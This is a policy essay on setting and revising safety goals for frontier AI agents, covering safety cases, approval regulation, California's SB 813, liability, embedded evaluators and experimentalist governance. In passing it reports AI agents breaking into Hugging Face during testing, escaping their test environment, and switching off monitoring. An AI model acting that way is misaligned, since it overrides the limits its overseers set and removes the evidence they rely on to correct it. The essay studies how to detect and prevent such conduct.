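Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad principles and make them more specific as they learn. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles cost more to enforce and leave companies less certain about what is required, but they suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would serve her purpose. Some duties could be specific from the start. Meanwhile, officials should supervise developers closely and build their own expertise.

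This advice rests on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
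- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The sixth is the most important. A regulator of frontier developers has one advantage over Montana's officers, who had to judge each driver without a fixed limit, because she supervises only a few companies and can compare them. Suppose she reviews ten developers under a duty to "take reasonable care that agents stay within their authorisation". Eight of them stop their agents from using passwords found in documents, and two do not. She can ask the two to explain themselves, publish guidance that treats the block as normal practice, and later make it a rule. She can do all this without setting an acceptable rate of oversteps. The weakness of this method is that all ten companies might be careless in the same way.

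Broad principles can let a regulator act on conduct that detailed rules alone might miss, but sometimes only years later. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) combined detailed rules with eleven broad principles, one of which required firms to treat customers fairly. Banks had sold many borrowers insurance on their loans that was unsuitable or on which they could never have claimed. When the FSA relied on its principles to make banks reconsider complaints, the banks argued in court that the specific rules should decide the matter. They lost in 2011, years after many of the sales, and the industry eventually paid out about £38 billion.

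The same regulator failed to stop banks from taking the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". This failure strengthens the case for the close supervision that Schuett and colleagues recommend. Without it, each company decides for itself what is safe enough under a broad principle.

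A regulator that starts with principles postpones choosing a goal, and developers must operate in the meantime without knowing what it will later call unreasonable. Schuett and colleagues think frontier developers can handle this uncertainty, which is plausible for a company with a large legal department. They say a more rule-based approach might be better if any of the seven assumptions fails.

### Who has to prove what

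A regulator who cannot measure risk well can still decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the limit for the invoice agent is 1 serious overstep in 1,000 tasks, and the agent has completed 300 trials without one. By the 3/*n* rule, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Under the same limit and with the same evidence, the agent stays on sale if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, but if the developer has to prove that it is safe, it stays off the market until it has completed about 3,000 trials without a serious overstep.

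The American review of thalidomide is a famous example. A company applied to sell the drug in the United States in September 1960. The law then allowed a drug to go on sale 60 days after an application unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more. She did not know at first that the drug caused birth defects, and no rule set how many injuries were too many. The drug was still not on sale in America when doctors abroad linked it to birth defects in late 1961. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

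Kelsey was right about thalidomide, but a regulator who can always ask for more evidence will also delay useful products. The patients those products would have helped are harder to identify than the patients a bad drug injures.

### The structure of a safety case

A developer can carry the burden of proof by making a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to identify the major hazards, explain how they controlled them, and get the regulator to accept the case.

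The argument starts with a main claim, such as "this agent is acceptably safe for chasing invoices in a small company". The developer divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly, and states the assumptions along the way. A simple case for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom tries to enter systems without permission | No attempts in 3,000 ordinary trial tasks | Did the agent recognise the trials? |
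| The developer's lock stops the attempts it makes | The lock stopped 3,000 ordered attempts | Would the agent's own attempts be more ingenious? |
| Staff would notice a successful login in time to limit the damage | Records of surprise drills | Did anyone run a drill at night? |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A limit that somebody has set | Who set it, and why there? |

No experiment can support the last claim. A British reviewer of an industrial site can use the bands of tolerable risk and the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. An AI reviewer without similar standards can still reject a case that misses a hazard or rests on weak evidence, but her only basis for accepting a good one is that she can't think of another objection.

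The method also requires the developer to propose the measures, so the regulator does not have to invent them all. A reviewer can see which assumption supports which claim, and can challenge the developer if that assumption later fails.

But a company that writes an argument that its own product is safe may convince itself. A participant in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe called this "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its models and data so that its plans look sound, though a disinterested observer would find problems. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods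 had flown for decades, and they left many of the hazards unresolved. An independent adviser had raised too few objections.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a year without a reported disaster as proof that its safeguards work. A regulator might therefore pay a separate team to look for flaws in each safety case, and judge that team by the ones it finds.

### What drug approval takes for granted

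Several people have proposed an "FDA for AI". Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that such a system centers on approval regulation, in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go on to the next stage. Companies follow the regulator's instructions on testing because they need this approval. They also have a reason to behave well after one product is approved, because they will need approval for the next. This incentive could be strong for AI developers, which release models often.

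Carpenter and Ezell then list what makes the system workable for drugs:

- The regulator can identify the product, which is usually a particular molecule.
- She knows which companies are developing drugs and can see when they run a trial.
- It is hard to develop and sell a medicine in secret, partly because doctors and insurers have to deal with it.
- Researchers know where to look for most kinds of harm, such as liver damage, and can assign probabilities to them.
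- Harmful effects tend to be common enough to appear in trials of a practical size.

Frontier AI fits this list poorly, partly because models change after the tests and several companies may share responsibility for the result. Carpenter and Ezell also point to harms that can spread from one system or person to others, and to "Knightian uncertainty", in which people cannot assign meaningful probabilities or even list what could go wrong. They don't rule out approval regulation, but they want governments to learn from other rules and better tests first.

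The FDA has no single acceptable rate of serious side effects for drugs. It weighs the benefits and risks of each drug for a stated use, so it might accept liver damage from a treatment for a deadly cancer but never from a headache pill. A regulator could judge an AI agent for one use in the same way. She would still be setting a goal each time, and companies would gradually learn from earlier approvals what risks she accepts. A general-purpose model would be much harder to judge, because she would have to weigh the benefits of helping millions of people write letters against a small chance of a catastrophe.

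A regulator also has to decide when to intervene. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people. AI can cause harm before release too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue, which would move the checkpoint much earlier. The reviewer would then have to judge an unfinished model and decide how much risk a training run may carry.

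The same month, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Regulators can use a capability threshold to decide which models need a safety case, but not how convincing the case must be.

### Licensed private regulators

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private companies to achieve them. Each AI developer has to buy regulation from one of these companies. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and can cancel a licence.

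Government oversight of the private regulators is essential, because developers would otherwise choose whichever regulator demanded the least. To notice that a regulator had become lax, officials would need to know what results it was supposed to deliver. The scheme therefore relies on a measurable goal more heavily than ordinary inspection does. New Zealand's private building certifiers worked under the loose standard of "adequate resistance", and neither they nor the officials above them stopped the leaks in time.

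A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, shows how much it matters who pays auditors. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became far more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers could catch false reports because the pollution limit was a number and they could measure the smoke again.

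### What California signed

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, lets the state officially recognize "independent verification organizations". A state agency will set criteria for these verifiers, including technical expertise, independence and management of conflicts of interest. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organization applying for recognition proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. A developer may pay its verifier, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

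Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given certification more force, but none of the following provisions survived. The March 2025 version offered civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes another version, in which courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later draft required the state to develop standards for assessing AI systems, and an analysis by the California State Assembly refers to audits against an "advanced safety standard".

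The final law does not require developers to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm article on Mondaq, says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

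The state will convene working groups to help identify standards, but SB 813 does not require it to decide how safe a model must be. Two approved verifiers could therefore count the same invoice agent's oversteps differently and reach different conclusions. Dropping the legal immunity was sensible, since a developer could otherwise have gained it by choosing the verifier with the most lenient method.

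A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". The law bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

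Even honest auditors may find it difficult to be independent. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to a report reproduced on the California Senate's *In The News* page. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A verifier that had to buy such access itself might not be able to afford a thorough investigation.

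California may soon go further. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws days after signing these two, and the recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under them the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and use. The state could also order a model's emergency shutdown and cap the development of AI that designs its own successors. Hadfield was one of the advisers, and the proposal is closer to her original scheme than SB 813 is, because the government would set the standard that verifiers apply. These are still recommendations, and the state would have to write the standards.

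### Europe waits for its standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail of its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to technical standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models.

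In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. Companies would have had to meet the main duties in August 2026 without the promised detail, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Because the EU had delegated the details, the standards bodies in effect controlled the timetable.

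Even a finished standard may not settle how much risk is acceptable. The Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until they can judge the remaining risk "acceptable". Medical device makers have a similar duty, and ISO 14971, their main international standard on risk management, requires them to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. It explains how to set the criteria and keep records, but doesn't supply a figure. A similar AI standard would give inspectors criteria and records to check, but the company would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

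Standards committees can settle technical questions well, such as how to record an agent's actions so that logs from different companies can be compared. They have a weaker claim to decide how often an agent may enter a stranger's computer, especially if most of the people with the time and money to attend work for the companies concerned.

### Leaving it to courts and insurers

Liability lets people who suffer harm claim compensation afterwards, so a legislature need not set a safety level in advance. Under the law of negligence, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if the cost of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

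*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose blocking stray passwords would cost the developer of the invoice agent $20,000 a year. Without the block, there is a 1 in 50 chance each year of a break-in that does $2 million of damage. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, so the developer should have paid for the block. If the chance were 1 in 200, the expected loss would be $10,000 and the developer could reasonably have left it out. The court needs the same probability that regulators have trouble estimating, though it at least knows how one accident happened.

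Courts can also require more than an industry's normal practice. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios that would have warned the crews of the weather. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. His reasoning partly answers the worry that ten AI developers might all be careless in the same way.

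Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes, however careful the developer was. The court has to value the damage, as in any accident case, but nobody has to define reasonable care or an acceptable rate of oversteps. The developer weighs the cost of each safeguard against the compensation it expects to pay.

That works only if the developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend $500 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. The same problem arose on a smaller scale in New Zealand, where many of the companies that built the houses had closed by the time the rot appeared,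 so local councils, and through them ratepayers, bore much of the cost.

Compulsory insurance can partly make up for the lack of a measurable target. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents will charge careless companies more, and may insist on particular safeguards. The legislature would have to choose how much cover to require, but a sum of money is easier to agree on than a probability. But insurers set their prices mainly from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. The American nuclear industry faced this difficulty in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents in full. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and put public money behind the private insurance. The limit made it possible to build reactors, but it also meant the industry would not pay the full cost of its worst accident.

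Compensation is of little use if an AI system kills very large numbers of people or permanently escapes human control. Liability suits the invoice agent much better. A customer whose system the agent entered could find the login in its own security records, put a price on the damage and sue a developer that is still in business. The lawsuit would also produce a public account of what went wrong, which a regulator could use to write a rule.

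## Can a regulator start with a provisional goal and correct it?

A regulator can plan from the start to correct herself by setting a rough goal, collecting reports on what happens under it, and changing the goal when the reports point to a better one. If she relies on lawsuits instead, she learns only from victims who can afford to sue.

Scholars call this experimentalist governance. Sabel and Zeitlin, in *Experimentalist governance*, argue that it suits problems whose precise goals nobody can fix in advance, so that people have to discover them while working on the problem. In a conference paper, Sabel and Zeitlin describe a cycle with four steps:

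1. A central body, the organisations it oversees and other interested groups agree on a broad goal and on ways to measure progress. Both are provisional.
2. Each organisation pursues the goal in its own way.
3. In return for this freedom, each reports its results regularly, and its peers compare them with the results of other methods.
4. The participants revise the goal, the measures and their own procedures.

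Like Lindblom's "branch" method, this approach lets people begin without settling every aim, but it makes reporting and comparison compulsory. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) adds that such systems often depend on a "penalty default", a fallback so unattractive that the parties would rather cooperate.

### How tuna fleets learned to spare dolphins

A clear example comes from the eastern Pacific, where schools of tuna swim beneath herds of dolphins. From the late 1950s, large fishing boats used the dolphins to find the tuna and surrounded both with nets, drowning many dolphins. In 1972 the US Congress told the American fleet to reduce serious harm to dolphins to "insignificant levels", approaching zero, but did not define "insignificant".

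The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, which manages the fishery, started a programme in 1976 to put observers on boats. Few boats took part until 1984, when Congress required countries exporting tuna to the United States to show that they regulated their fleets comparably. The first reliable count followed, and the estimate of dolphins killed by non-American fleets rose from 40,000 in 1985 to 112,000 in 1986.

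Better counting probably explains most of that rise, so an official who judged the programme by its totals would have wrongly thought it was failing. An AI regulator should expect a similar rise when she first requires developers to report oversteps.

The observers also learned which practices killed dolphins, such as setting nets at sundown, in strong currents or with faulty gear. The Commission asked crews what worked and taught it to others in workshops. But fleets did not widely adopt the new methods until Congress threatened them again in 1988. Countries could lose access to the American market if, after a one-year grace period, their boats killed dolphins at a rate more than 25% above that of American boats.

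In 1992 the fishing countries agreed to cap dolphin deaths at fewer than 5,000 by 1999, less than a twentieth of the 1986 estimate. Each qualified boat got a share of the allowed deaths, and every boat able to set nets around dolphins had to carry an observer. The agreement was not binding, but De Burca and colleagues report that all the signatories complied and that death rates fell below the lowest the American fleet had previously achieved.

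The number came twenty years after the goal, when the countries knew what careful crews could do. But much of the progress came from the trade threats, and the example comes from scholars who favour the approach. The problem also suited the method unusually well, because observers can count dead dolphins and a fleet that kills too many can do better next season.

### Rules that produce evidence

An AI regulator could start with the principle suggested earlier, that agents need permission to enter other people's systems. To improve that rule, she would need incident reports, outsiders who can inspect the companies, the power to change the rule quickly, and a date or event that forces her to reconsider it.

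Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, explain why she need not wait for proof of harm before demanding the first two. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring printed nutrition facts is process regulation. Ignorance about AI's risks can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

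Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering models, having companies and outsiders assess risks, monitoring models after release, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one at the national level, a government institute to study AI. The state laws described earlier have since added others.

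Companies may object that reports are a burden and will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do the most demanding items, and that a report leads to a stricter rule only if somebody concludes from it that the rule is needed.

They call their measures "risk-agnostic", meaning that a government can adopt them without deciding which dangers matter most. This is less true of incident reports, because somebody has to define an incident. California's narrow definition of loss of control excludes escapes that cause no harm. A regulator with a provisional goal should therefore set the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for harm. The developer could include every attempt by the invoice agent to use a stray password in a quarterly count, and report every successful login to a real customer's system within days.

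A regulator also needs permission to act on what she learns. A legislature could put the purpose in the statute and let the regulator choose the measure and the target number. American export officials used similar freedom to ban Nvidia's redesigned chips.

### What people could say after July 2026

During 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reached real systems without authorisation. The attack on Hugging Face in July led California to sue OpenAI on 16 November. No court has tested the allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, but the complaint shows how much more precisely an official can describe a failure after seeing one.

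| What California alleges | A requirement that a regulator could now write |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removed or omitted safeguards while training and testing its models | Limits on access apply during training and testing, as well as after release |
| The test environment was "flawed and exploitable" | Before testing a dangerous model, the developer has skilled people try to break out of the environment |
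| OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped | The developer investigates every unexplained outside connection and records what it found |
| OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days later | The developer detects an escape itself and stops the agents within a set time |

These requirements turn "stay within what it was authorised to do" into duties about when the limit applies and who must notice a breach.

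OpenAI also became more specific about its safety measures. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It has since created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

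California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A court may disagree, but any developer would find it much harder to argue that a second attack of this kind was unforeseeable. One incident can therefore make a duty of "reasonable care" more definite without anyone amending it.

A regulator risks writing her rules around the last accident. The rules in the table cover sealed test environments in detail but don't address an agent that talks an employee into handing over access. Casper and colleagues warn that policy based only on existing evidence neglects harms that have not happened yet.

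### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators have to work inside a company while it trains and uses its models. It argues that outsiders who see only the finished model could not have caught the July attack, because the attack arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to such "embedded evaluators", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company too. Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

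On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its risk analysis.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators and narrower terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out alongside Altman's promise:

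| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers one training run |
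| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

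The embedded teams have had little time to publish, but a separate project METR began at Anthropic earlier in the year suggests what deep access can produce. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outside reviewer had questioned whether a developer was still within a provisional limit, which rarely happens when developers assess themselves.

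The public could not check METR's reasoning in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show competitors how to go faster.

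That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a law could require developers to let a public official read such reports too. The official could then compare companies, which evaluators working under separate confidentiality agreements cannot easily do. The official could also help choose the evaluators, as the Tuna Commission did when it nominated half the observers under the 1992 agreement. Transluce, by contrast, needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team.

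### When one failure is too many

The tuna fleets learned from the deaths of tens of thousands of dolphins, but a regulator cannot learn the same way from an AI system that kills thousands of people or permanently escapes human control, because it may be unable to correct its goal after the first failure.

Supporters of provisional goals can answer that regulators learn from near misses too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody, but their behaviour exposed weaknesses that a more dangerous model could exploit. American pilots have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly.

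AI companies have less reason to be candid. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing down hazards, because an opponent could use the documents in court. California's case against OpenAI cites the company's own published findings. A regulator who wants honest reports might therefore punish concealed breaches far more heavily than reported ones, while still letting victims claim compensation.

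People can also misread a near miss. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in shuttle booster rockets on earlier flights, but managers took the safe returns as a sign that the seals could withstand the gas. Challenger had flown nine successful missions, but that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

There may also be no near miss to learn from. OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A more capable agent that did this successfully would remove the evidence that the cycle of correction depends on.

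Another reply is to begin with a strict limit and relax it as evidence accumulates. Suppose the invoice agent has completed 3,000 trial tasks without a serious overstep. The regulator lets it do 3,000 real ones. If those are clean too, she allows 6,000 more, then 12,000, so that each step is as large as all the previous ones together. By the 3/*n* rule, the agent's overstep rate after *n* clean tasks is probably below 3/*n*. The next *n* tasks should therefore bring, on average, no more than about

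*n* × 3/*n* = 3

serious oversteps. Twelve clean steps would take the agent to about 12 million tasks, without ever exposing customers to more than a few likely oversteps at once.

Finding out that the limit was too loose is acceptable if it takes three stray logins, but not if it takes three catastrophes, whatever the step size. The calculation also assumes that the model and its tasks stay the same, so giving the agent access to payroll would start a new experiment.

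A provisional goal suits decisions about invoice agents, monitoring and reporting, because the regulator can correct her mistakes there. Before a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help to make a biological weapon, she needs a reason to expect it to be safe. If the developer cannot supply one, the regulator may have to keep a strict limit in place indefinitely, which would also prevent whatever good the model would have done.

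Political disagreement may narrow the first kind too. De Burca and colleagues find that experimentalist governance tends to appear where governments do not fundamentally disagree. Fishing countries could all accept that fewer dolphins should die, but governments and AI companies still dispute whether to limit frontier development at all.

### When provisional rules become permanent

A provisional rule can also last too long. Companies build products and hire staff to meet it, and those that have paid to comply may defend it against a better one. An official who set the rule may not want to admit that it was wrong.

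Regulators can revise a rule often without learning from it, as the repeated increases in the American supercomputer limit showed. A useful review has to cover whether to replace the measure as well as whether to change the number. Someone other than the rule's author should probably write the review, and the regulator should have to publish the reviewer's conclusions.

Scheduled and triggered reviews catch different problems. An annual review would pick up gradual changes, such as agents taking on longer tasks or nearly every developer passing the test easily. A trigger would start a review within days of a sudden event, such as an agent entering a real system without permission. Evidence that suggests the measure is unreliable should also trigger a review, for example when two tests of whether agents stay in scope rank the same models in opposite orders.

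The regulator must also decide what happens if she misses the review deadline. If the rule expires, developers who dislike it gain by delaying the review. If it stays as it is, nobody has much reason to hurry. A stricter limit that takes effect automatically would give developers a reason to hand over their evidence on time, much as the threat of losing the American market did for the tuna fleets. But it would also punish them for delays the regulator caused, so she would need enough staff to finish the review on time, and a court or legislature would need the power to extend the deadline if she didn't.
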